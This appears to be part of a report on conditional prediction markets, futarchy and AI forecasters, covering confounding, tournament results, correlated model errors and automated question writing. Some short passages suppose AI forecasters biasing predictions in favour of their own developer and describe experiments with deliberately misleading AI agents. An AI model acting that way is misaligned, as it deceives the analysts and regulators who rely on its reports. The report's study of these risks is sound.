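The possible refund makes research less worthwhile. Suppose a trader puts the chance of an incident after passage at 30% and the price is 20 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents per contract if the bill passes. If the bill has only a 5% chance of passing, her expected gain falls to half a cent, and 20 cents of her money stays in the market until the bill passes or fails. A sponsor could restore her incentive to do research by raising b from $100 to $2,000. This costs no more on average than an ordinary market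 with b = $100, but the sponsor's maximum loss on a market that opens at 50% rises from $69.31 to $1,386.

Even if traders research carefully, the two prices may not reflect the bill's effect. For example, a bill might have no effect on incidents, but alarming news about AI before the vote would make both its passage and a later incident more likely.

| | If alarming news arrives | If it doesn't |
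|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the bill passes | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious incident, with or without the bill | 40% | 10% |

The overall chance of an incident is 19%. But the bill passes mostly when there is alarming news, so the correct price is 31.6 cents in the "if it passes" market and 14.8 cents in the "if it fails" market. A journalist could easily report that traders expect the bill to double the risk. If the bill actually prevented a third of incidents, the "if it passes" price would still be 21 cents, and the bill would still look harmful. It would have to prevent 53% of incidents for the two prices to be equal.

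Srinivasan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a health measure is politically feasible only when many people are dying. Markets could then predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even if it works. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the common cause is whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea, which affects both who wins a US election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

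In each of these cases, traders have correctly estimated what will happen if the bill passes, but a legislator needs to know what passing it would cause.

### Letting the market choose

A decision market uses conditional prices to choose a policy. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* describes contracts for comparing the chance of war if the US moves troops with the chance if it doesn't. In futarchy, his proposal for governing a country this way, voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and market prices would determine which policies are likely to raise it.

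The simplest rule is to adopt the option with the best price. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls this the MAX rule and points out that such rules don't always give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a regulator will require either audits or licences, whichever has the higher predicted chance of a year without a serious incident. The current prices are 50% for audits and 10% for licences, but one trader knows that the true chances are 60% and 55%.

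If she corrects both prices, the regulator chooses audits. With b = $100, she expects to earn $2.01 for raising the audits price from 50% to 60%, and she gets a refund on her licences trade. If she instead leaves the audits price at 50% and raises the licences price to 55%, the regulator chooses licences, the worse policy, and she expects to earn $62.57.

In 2011 Yiling Chen and her co-authors showed how to remove this temptation. The regulator must give every option some chance of being chosen, and must divide the reward on the chosen option by that chance. If licences have a 1% chance, traders receive 100 times the usual reward when the regulator picks them. The small chance and the large reward cancel out, so the trader expects to earn $62.57 for correcting the price of licences and another $2.01 for correcting the price of audits, however the prices affect the decision.

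*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes two drawbacks of this method. The regulator must sometimes adopt a policy that everyone expects to be worse, and if the chance of adopting it is very small, the rewards become extremely volatile. In the example, if the regulator picked licences, the trader would receive about $17,000 for a safe year and owe about $6,900 for an unsafe one. The paper proposes asking forecasters about a proxy instead, then using their answers to choose without randomness. The proxy must be closely related to the real outcome, and for AI incidents such a proxy may be as hard to find as a good warning sign for extinction.

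An agency could reasonably choose at random which companies to audit first, but Congress seems much less likely to use a dice roll to pass a bill it had rejected.

### The dispute over futarchy

The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that letting a market make the decision doesn't turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. In one example, market prices determine which of two coins is flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but Dynomight would bid more for coin B. If other traders discover that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall, his bet will be cancelled and he will get his money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, he will win.

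Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix this if the market cancels bets when the final price is below some threshold. Two traders might agree about everything that happens above the threshold but disagree about what would happen below it. Both would get a refund below the threshold, so the payout can't depend on their disagreement, and they would bid the same despite their different estimates of the outcome.

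Commenters on the post objected that a bid can change which coin the market flips. If a trader pushes coin B into first place without knowing anything about it, she can't assume that somebody else must have learned it was good, so she should sell. The objection weakens the example when traders have no better-informed competitors to rely on, but not when they expect someone to inspect the coin before the market closes.

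Bolton Bailey ran the coin market as an experiment and, 24 hours before it closed, revealed what coin B was. As Dynomight had predicted, traders priced coin B far above coin A before the announcement. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right when the market closed, but described a variant in which they could stay biased until the last moment because nobody knows when the decision will come. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices would be biased in both cases. In his view, this happens only when new information arrives after traders set prices and somebody then uses it to decide. For the variant, he proposes holding a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

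The AI bill shows why timing matters. Before anyone knows whether there will be alarming news, the two prices are 31.6 and 14.8 cents. Once traders know, the two prices are equal, at 40 cents if the news has come and 10 cents if it won't, which correctly shows that the bill has no effect.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade, announcing the decision time clearly and, ideally, letting the market decide directly. He thinks the bias would rarely be large. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of proposals that would otherwise pass, because occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one.

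In the bill example, random rejections help only if they have their own market. If they are counted with all other failures, the "if it fails" price rises only from 14.8 to 15.1 cents. If a market pays out only after a random rejection, its price is 31.6 cents, the same as the "if it passes" price, and traders can see that the bill has no effect. But that market would have only a 1.25% chance of paying out, so few people would research it without a very large subsidy.

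*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects Hanson's main defence. In its example, a market decides whether to build a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. The bull is a waste of money, but traders believe that a country would approve it only in good times. They therefore treat approval as a sign of a strong economy, the "if approved" price rises, and the market approves the bull. The market could also reject an economic rescue package because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. The bias comes from what traders believe about one another, so it can persist even when the market makes the decision.

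The same post argues against using a few random decisions to settle the bets while officials follow the prices the rest of the time. If only 1% of decisions are random, a company that wants a government contract could bid up its own price and get a refund in 99% of cases. When officials follow the price 80% of the time, the company could afford to risk more than 150 times the contract's value. However, traders who bet against the company would get refunds just as often. If the platform drew the random number soon after trading closed, their money would not be tied up for long, and they might be willing to bet large sums against the company.

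The disagreement over the bronze bull depends on how much traders still don't know at the time of the decision. Hanson is right if the final price already reflects everything they know about the economy, because approval then reveals nothing new. But if many traders hold private information that the price hasn't absorbed, each can learn something from approval about what the others know. Markets are most useful in the second case, so the objection is more serious than Hanson allows.

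There is little evidence from real decisions. In the 2000s, Ford ran an internal market on whether customers would like possible car features. It paid out only on features that Ford later tested. Traders were much too optimistic about the cheaper contracts. The post suggests they assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some hidden merit, but they may also have expected refunds on untested features. Some cryptocurrency projects let markets choose between proposals. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone could write a proposal that raises the "if passed" price without creating any value, and concludes that a secure system needs people to review proposals first.

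Hanson and Dynomight agree more than their titles suggest. Both would distrust prices set months before a decision that someone else will make with new information, as in a market on an AI bill in Congress. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like any other correlation.

An analyst could reduce the bias by comparing the two prices just before the final vote, but the result is often clear by then. If the bill has a 98% chance of passing, the "if it fails" market has only a 2% chance of paying out, so few traders will bother to correct its price. Hanson also suggests letting people with inside information trade, but that would mean letting congressional staff bet on bills they are drafting, a practice critics already want regulators to stop.

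## AI systems as forecasters and traders

An AI forecaster can answer a conditional question without the traders, subsidy and refund plan that a conditional market needs, but an analyst still has to decide how much to trust the answer.

### From a question to a number

Most AI forecasters have an ordinary language model follow much the same steps as a careful human forecaster. Suppose an analyst asks whether the EU will fine a frontier AI developer by the end of 2027. The system might first split this into whether the European Commission will open a formal case, whether it will then find a breach, and whether it will then decide on a fine in time. If the system puts these at, say, 60%, 50% and 40%, the chance of a fine is 12%. Each part is easier to research than the whole, but the answer will be too low if the system overlooks another route, such as a fine from a national authority.

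The next step is search. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how Cassi AI's system writes search queries, retrieves recent documents and filters out irrelevant or outdated ones. According to Metaculus, GreeneiBot2, the winner of its spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the pages linked in the resolution criteria.

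Speed and thoroughness are probably AI systems' clearest advantages over people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system researched one question by reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. But these systems still can't open some web pages that people read easily.

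The model then makes an estimate. Metaculus gives its own bots a standard prompt for yes-or-no questions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

A model can misread a source in any one run, so developers usually collect several estimates, often from different companies' models. If five runs on the EU question give 8%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 40%, the mean is 17.8% but the median is 14%. Using the median limits the effect of the 40% estimate if it was a mistake. Cassi's system instead has another language model read the reasoning behind the estimates and produce the final forecast.

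Finally, some developers correct for their system's past errors. If events it forecast at 70% have happened 78% of the time, they can raise its odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 70% into 78% and 30% into 22% (own calculation). Others cap forecasts at, say, 2% and 98%, because a single confident mistake can badly worsen a logarithmic score. That may help in a tournament, but a capped system can't forecast a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

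Developers can test each change by rerunning the system on old questions, using only the information available at the time. It is hard to rule out that the system had access to later information, because the model may have learned the outcomes during training. Live tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

### Bots against professionals

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 Metaculus questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose ten bots for the opposing team by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 used for the comparison couldn't affect the selection. For yes-or-no questions, it used each team's median forecast.

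The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 it had scored −20.03, with an interval of −28.63 to −11.41. These scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave to what happened. Roughly, where the professionals gave the actual outcome 60%, the 2025 bots gave it 49% and the 2026 bots gave it just over 59% (own calculation).

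The table shows all six seasons, using the scores that Wilson reports.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

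The improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck, but the change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be. A score close to zero doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and the result was close only because the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did better.

Individual professionals have kept a larger lead over the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The bot team also did worse on yes-or-no questions in spring, scoring −2.51 on 63 of them and +3.47 on 21 questions about quantities. Most questions about AI governance are yes-or-no, but these samples are too small to show that the difference is real.

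An AI system then won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition between people and bots, on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, while the cup was under way, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Alexander. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told journalists he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

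The win is weaker evidence than the comparison with the professionals. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and one season has only about 50 questions. Telling the Future calls such successes "exhibition results". The cup also covers only four months, so it provides little evidence about performance on questions that take years to resolve.

### ForecastBench and its old human forecasts

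The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict, while market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had "likely" reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

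By September, superforecasters scored 68.9 points on the benchmark's accuracy index, the best AI system scored 68.8 and the general public scored 62.8, according to Harford in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*.

Three weeks after the July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the benchmark was comparing AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old human forecasts. All of those forecasts came from one round in July 2024. Human forecasters now have better tools too, and many of the best use AI for research.

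The objection is fair, since the institute itself warned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But the Metaculus results also show a very small gap, and they don't depend on extrapolation, because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about unusual events. However, an AI system with web search may find the market's current price or news reports about it, so some of its accuracy could come from the traders. It might do worse on a question that no market covers.

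The academics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will match trained people at forecasting geopolitical events but won't meaningfully outperform them, because much of what trained people can't already predict is unpredictable. Alexander thinks the next year or two will show whether they are right about this limit.

AI forecasters have also made money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, gained about 6% between June and September on a portfolio that started at $100,000. Making a profit requires finding wrong prices, which is easier than outperforming superforecasters. A bot can also check hundreds of markets a week and bet only where the price looks most wrong. The Preseen founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his gains because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

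### Accuracy on questions about AI

No published score seems to cover AI questions alone. Artificial intelligence was one of 17 categories in Metaculus's spring tournament. If the categories had been equally common, the professionals would have answered only about six AI questions (own calculation), far too few for a useful comparison.

Forecasts about AI may well be less accurate than forecasts on other subjects. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. Each of these seven famous mathematics problems has a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, though mathematicians may need years to validate it.

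One event happening after being given a 5% chance proves little, but human forecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the best system had reached 94% by September. These errors have a common cause, faster progress than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to several independent ones.

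AI forecasters could easily share that mistake, since they draw on what human experts publish. Advice to favour the status quo, such as that in Metaculus's prompt, could make the mistake worse. That advice is sensible for most elections and wars, but it is hard to apply to a benchmark score that has doubled in a year, because there is no obvious status quo.

Governance questions pose a different problem because the important ones often have no close precedent. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's answer was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at, but admitted that this was a "bad look". His doubt is reasonable but offers little reassurance, because almost any forecaster would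 consider such an elaborate treaty unlikely. The roughly twofold difference between the systems also matters more here than it would for an election.

Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters.

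They also suggested that a system could approach causal questions by forecasting every combination of the factors that might affect both the law and incidents, then comparing cases that differ only in whether the law passes. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which are too many for people to forecast in practice but manageable for a program. The comparison still depends on someone thinking of the right factors.

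The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This lets them see what would have happened otherwise, which they can't do with real laws. Understanding causes in *Freeciv* doesn't guarantee that a system will judge Congress correctly, but a system's forecasts about an AI bill would be hard to trust if it failed in the game.

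### The price of a forecast

In July 2026, Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 to forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. New users received $20 in free credits, enough for about four questions. In September, Hindustan Times reported that a FutureSearch forecast cost a few dollars, while one from human superforecasters cost over $10,000 and took a week.

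The table (own calculation) shows what it would cost to keep forecasts on 1,000 questions up to date for a year.

| Price per forecast | Updated weekly | Updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $260,000 | $60,000 |
| $8 | $416,000 | $96,000 |
| $10,000 (human superforecasters) | $520 million | $120 million |

The AI forecasts are cheap only compared with the human ones. A sponsor could open LMSR markets on the same 1,000 questions at 50%, with b = $100, and lose at most $69,315 in total. But she would need people to trade in them, which the AI forecasts don't require. She could also spend less on the AI forecasts by updating them only when there was relevant news, or by using an ordinary chatbot. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November that chatbots were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

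AI forecasters can give probabilities for many questions that exchanges won't or can't list. US law may keep a contract on a mass-casualty AI incident off an exchange, but it doesn't stop an analyst from asking an AI forecaster how likely such an incident is. Nobody has to tie up money for 20 years to get a forecast about 2046. The analyst can also ask about an unpublished statement without making it public, though the forecasting company will see what she typed.

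AI forecasters' accuracy is least certain on 20-year forecasts and on catastrophes that have never happened. Their record comes mostly from events that resolve within months. Nobody has comparable results for either kind of question, and nobody will ever have them for human extinction. When an exchange refuses to list such a question, readers can see that it has no market price, but an AI forecaster will usually answer it with a precise-looking number.

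### AI traders in very small markets

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that AI traders could make very small markets workable. Few people would spend a day on research to win $10, but a program might if the research cost less than $10. Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on every question, which would let ordinary people open markets on whatever they wanted to know.

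Under the LMSR, if the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%, a trader who moves the price to 60% expects to earn about 2% of b. The table (own calculation) shows how large b must be for this profit to cover the cost of her research.

| Cost of the research | b needed to break even | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $497,000 | $344,000 |
| $8 | $397 | $275 |
| $1 | $50 | $34 |
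| 10 cents | $5 | $3.44 |

So Buterin is right that cheaper research makes much smaller markets possible, but markets on rare events still need a larger subsidy. If the price is 2% and the true chance is 4%, an $8 forecast pays for itself only when the liquidity parameter b is above about $1,010. At that level, the sponsor could lose almost $4,000 if the event happens.

These figures also apply only if the trader already suspects an error. If only one price in five is wrong, she has to research five questions to find the error, and the necessary subsidy is five times as large.

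Instead of subsidizing a market, a sponsor could buy the $8 forecast directly. If the AI trader attracted by her subsidy uses the same system, she pays at least as much for the same forecast through the market. A market is more useful when she doesn't know which AI forecaster is best, because the better ones should take money from the worse ones. It also gives people a reason to contribute information that isn't online.

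Cheap AI traders can still profit only if someone else loses money. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon, leaving little profit for ordinary traders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Once bots have corrected the price on a question that attracts few other traders, they can profit only from one another or from a sponsor.

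### How well language models trade

Forecasting well doesn't guarantee trading well. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026, giving each trader $1,000 per event. A language-model trader lost 2.77% overall. A program that traded at random lost 0.13%, and one that followed a simple rule, buying after unusual price falls and selling after unusual rises, gained 1.67%.

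The language model lost more money than the random program because it traded far more contracts, 2,077 compared with 83. Per contract, it lost slightly less, 5.3 cents compared with 6.2 cents (own calculation). The most useful lesson is that a bot with no real advantage loses more money the more it trades. The test shows little about AI traders in general, because it covered only four events and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model.

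In a larger experiment, Galanis (2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*) tested whether AI traders can learn from one another's trades, which is how a market is supposed to combine what different people know. In each of 1,772 markets of varying difficulty, three language-model traders received private clues about a Yes/No question. The clues together determined the answer, but no trader had all of them. The traders then took turns trading with an automated market maker.

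In the two easier kinds of market, the median final price for the correct answer was almost 100%. It was 73% in the third kind and 50% in the hardest, no better than if nobody had traded. The hardest kind resembles a puzzle in which each person can see whether the others' faces are dirty but not whether their own is, and must work it out from what the others do. People usually struggle with such puzzles at about the same level of difficulty.

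Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They did better in the three easier kinds of market but not in the hardest, where their prices tended to stay near 50% instead of moving strongly toward the wrong outcome. Telling the traders what had worked in earlier markets didn't help, and neither did more rounds of trading.

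These results are fairly encouraging for simple cases. If one AI trader has read a technical report and another has read a court filing, the price can probably reflect both. But most AI traders search the same public web, so on many questions they will have little separate information to combine.

### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence agreement among AI traders provides. They put ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into an LMSR market with b = $100. Each copy started with $100 and bought an answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeded the current price. The copies traded in random order for three rounds on each question and carried their winnings over to the next, so successful copies could place larger bets.

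The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The market chose the correct one 67.6% of the time, while one copy working alone managed 70.2%. That gap is well within the margin of error, but neither ten copies nor forty gave a large improvement.

The reason is that the copies mostly got the same questions wrong. The pairwise correlation of their errors was 0.70. The effective number of independent forecasters is

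N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where the denominator is the same factor that increased a sponsor's risk on correlated questions. Ten copies at ρ = 0.70 are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.43.

If each forecast is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, averaging ten independent forecasts would reduce the typical error to 3.2 points. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.70, averaging ten would reduce it only to 8.5 points, and averaging a thousand to 8.4 (own calculation). Averaging removes mistakes that differ between copies of a model, such as one run misreading a date, but not mistakes caused by a false belief that all the copies acquired in training or a misleading news story that they all found.

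Using different models helps to some extent. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four different families, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

They trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour answers that people prefer. In one pair of 70-billion-parameter models that differed by this stage, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, but accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. A majority vote of three independent forecasters who were each right 67.9% of the time would be right only 75.7% of the time (own calculation). That is less accurate than the better model alone, so it would be a mistake to choose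 less accurate models just because they disagree more.

The exact figure of 1.4 probably doesn't apply to today's best AI forecasters. The study used small models without search tools, on factual questions chosen because people often get them wrong, and the models were almost always 90 to 100% confident. The figure also measures how often errors coincide, not how a market price forms. Today's forecasters should still share errors, though, because many commercial ones rely on the same few companies' models and the same web pages. FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% therefore support each other less than two independent forecasts would.

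Metaculus's tournaments provide a rough test of bot teams on real forecasting questions. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. Weak bots explain at least part of that decline, so it doesn't cleanly measure correlation among the bots. The results still suggest that a sponsor should pay for only a few good forecasters that use different models and sources.

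Begin and colleagues found that when nine of ten AI agents were honest, letting them debate before answering was more accurate than having them trade in a market, at 74.0% compared with 67.6%. When nine of ten were trying to mislead, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. A private panel might therefore let its agents debate, while a market open to anonymous bots needs more of the protection that comes from making each bot risk money.

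### Forecasts about the forecaster's own developer

One question in Metaculus's spring tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. GreeneiBot2, the winning bot, uses OpenAI's models in its research. An AI system could favour its developer in such a forecast, perhaps by underestimating the chance of a fine, a safety failure or a strict new law.

Alexander suggests that a company might bias its model's forecasts, or that a government might force it to, but gives no example of either. The tournament results don't show whether this happens, because a bot could be accurate on average across hundreds of questions and still be biased in favor of one company on the five questions about that company.

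Researchers could test whether models are biased about their own developers by asking models from several companies the same questions about each company. If a model's forecasts usually differ from the others' by about 10 points in either direction, chance alone would typically produce an average tilt of about 1 point across 100 unrelated questions about its developer (own calculation), so a tilt of 5 points would stand out. Researchers could run this test before the questions resolve, but a difference wouldn't prove bias, because a model might know more about its developer's products than the other models do. Researchers would still need the outcomes to tell which forecasts were better.

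Until someone publishes such a test, an analyst asking whether OpenAI will be fined can at least include models from other companies and check whether OpenAI's is the outlier. This wouldn't reveal a bias that all AI companies share, such as an interest in weak regulation, so for a question about a new AI law it also seems worth paying for a few human forecasts.

Forecasting companies can have a more ordinary conflict of interest. FutureSearch sells forecasts and bets its own money on Kalshi. If it held a large position on an AI bill, it would profit from persuading customers to move the price in its favour. There is no sign that it has done this, but buyers could reasonably ask any forecasting company to disclose its bets on the questions they pay it to answer.

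## Writing and choosing questions in large numbers

AI systems can produce forecasts faster than people can write good questions for them. FutureSearch, the company that charged Alexander $8 for a forecast, has built a system that also writes the questions and looks up the answers months later.

Before FutureSearch, IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* programme, which funded SciCast, aimed to find questions in scientific papers and patents and to have thousands of scientists and engineers help write and resolve them. FutureSearch gives nearly all of that work to language models.

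### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of its question-generation system that began in autumn 2025. The system started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. For each text, a language model with web search proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in total. Without search, a model might ask whether a space mission will fly this year when the agency has already moved it to next year.

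A second model turned each rough question into a full one, with definitions, a start date, a deadline and a source. Its instructions suggest replacing a vague event with a measurable part of it. For example, a question about whether China and Taiwan will "go to war" could become one about whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, which is easier to settle.

Three more models then checked each question. One judged whether more research would lead to a better forecast, another whether readers would agree on the answer, and a third whether an AI agent could find that answer later. The system kept only questions that got the top rating from all three. It then grouped similar questions and had another model look for duplicates to remove. That left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those it had drafted.

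A program can discard nine out of ten draft questions, which would waste most of a person's working time. The approach relies on bad questions being easier to recognise than good ones are to write. That seems right for questions with a missing deadline or a source that doesn't exist. It's less certain for subtle ambiguities, because language models both write and check the questions and may miss the same flaws in both roles.

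Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75.2%, rejected 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, which would be 81.9%. A count of 112 would fit both the percentage and the total.)

### Looking up the answers

In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. The system recorded 436 questions as Yes and 1,058 as No, and annulled five.

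An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes per question even with help from AI. The system had resolved four of them incorrectly: one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two that it should have annulled. It had correctly annulled one other, so three of the 100 questions had no fair answer.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the observed 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by assuming every error rate is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the sample.

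Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of human-written questions, but their interval for the system's annulment rate includes 8%, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the system because all its questions closed within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or a law to change.

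The system's agents do well when an event would be front-page news, because finding no report of it is good evidence that it didn't happen, but they do worse on obscure official actions. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no search results reporting this and got the answer wrong, because a proper check required the list's own database. They also tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

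Another question was whether a US government webpage would list new road-safety grants between two dates. Gemini read only the current page, where it found a "last updated" date in the right period. Opus 4.5 sometimes found archived copies and compared them. A question about whether an AI developer will quietly weaken its published safety policy by a given date would need the same comparison, because an agent that reads only the current page could easily miss the change.

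### Ten thousand questions

At an error rate of 4.9%, a set of 10,000 questions would contain about 490 wrong resolutions, or from 160 to 980 using the interval. Checking all 10,000 by hand at 13 minutes each would take 2,167 hours, more than a year of full-time work. These totals are this report's own calculations, as are the other worked figures below unless a source is named.

If Yes and No are both common, a few hundred errors may not matter much. Suppose the system wrongly records a Yes for 1% of the questions whose answer is No, which is close to what the hand check found. If the true answer is Yes for 29% of 10,000 questions, about 71 of the nearly 3,000 recorded Yeses will be false, or roughly 2%.

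If every question were about an event with a 1% chance, there would be about 100 real Yeses and 99 false ones, so about half of the recorded Yeses would be wrong. A forecaster who correctly said 1% each time would get a Brier score of 0.0196, while one who said 2% would get 0.0195 and appear slightly more accurate. If the events had a 0.1% chance, there would be about ten false Yeses for every real one.

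False Yeses are probably much rarer for the most dramatic events, since no agent is likely to report a nuclear explosion that didn't happen. They are more of a risk for rare but undramatic events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission. News reports of such incidents may not make clear whether a person gave the instruction or whether the losses passed the threshold.

One remedy is to check only the recorded Yeses by hand, which would take about 43 hours in the 1% example. This wouldn't find break-ins that the system recorded as No, which may be the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

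### The source texts decide what gets asked

Bosse and colleagues sorted the 1,499 questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI. The largest was regulatory and policy actions, with 337 questions. Gaza diplomacy had 121, hurricanes and extreme weather had 84, and commercial space launches had 58.

This follows from the choice of texts. The news articles covered a wide mix of recent world events, and the revenue forecasts provided one text for each S&P 500 company, regardless of industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had none because they were not publicly traded. A sponsor who wanted AI questions could feed the system draft laws, incident reports and developers' safety policies instead. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for future question sets.

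Better texts wouldn't remove every bias. News articles often report that an institution plans to do something, which leads to the question of whether it will do so within three months. Bosse and colleagues found that such questions almost always resolve No, because large institutions are slow. A system reading about AI regulation would probably write hundreds of them. Questions drawn from news also can't cover an incident that a company has kept secret.

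The instructions call for questions that will resolve by the end of the year and have a probability between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%. These limits are sensible for comparing AI forecasters, as FutureSearch wanted to do, but they would exclude most questions about catastrophes and any that depend on the next decade.

### What an answer is worth

A question's value depends on what its answer would change. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster by 2040 that would cause $1 billion of damage. Learning the answer to a question that resolves sooner, such as whether a developer will shut down a misbehaving model, would move her estimate up or down. The value of information measures how far she should expect it to move.

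McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, use this formula, where U is the distant outcome and c is the nearer event:

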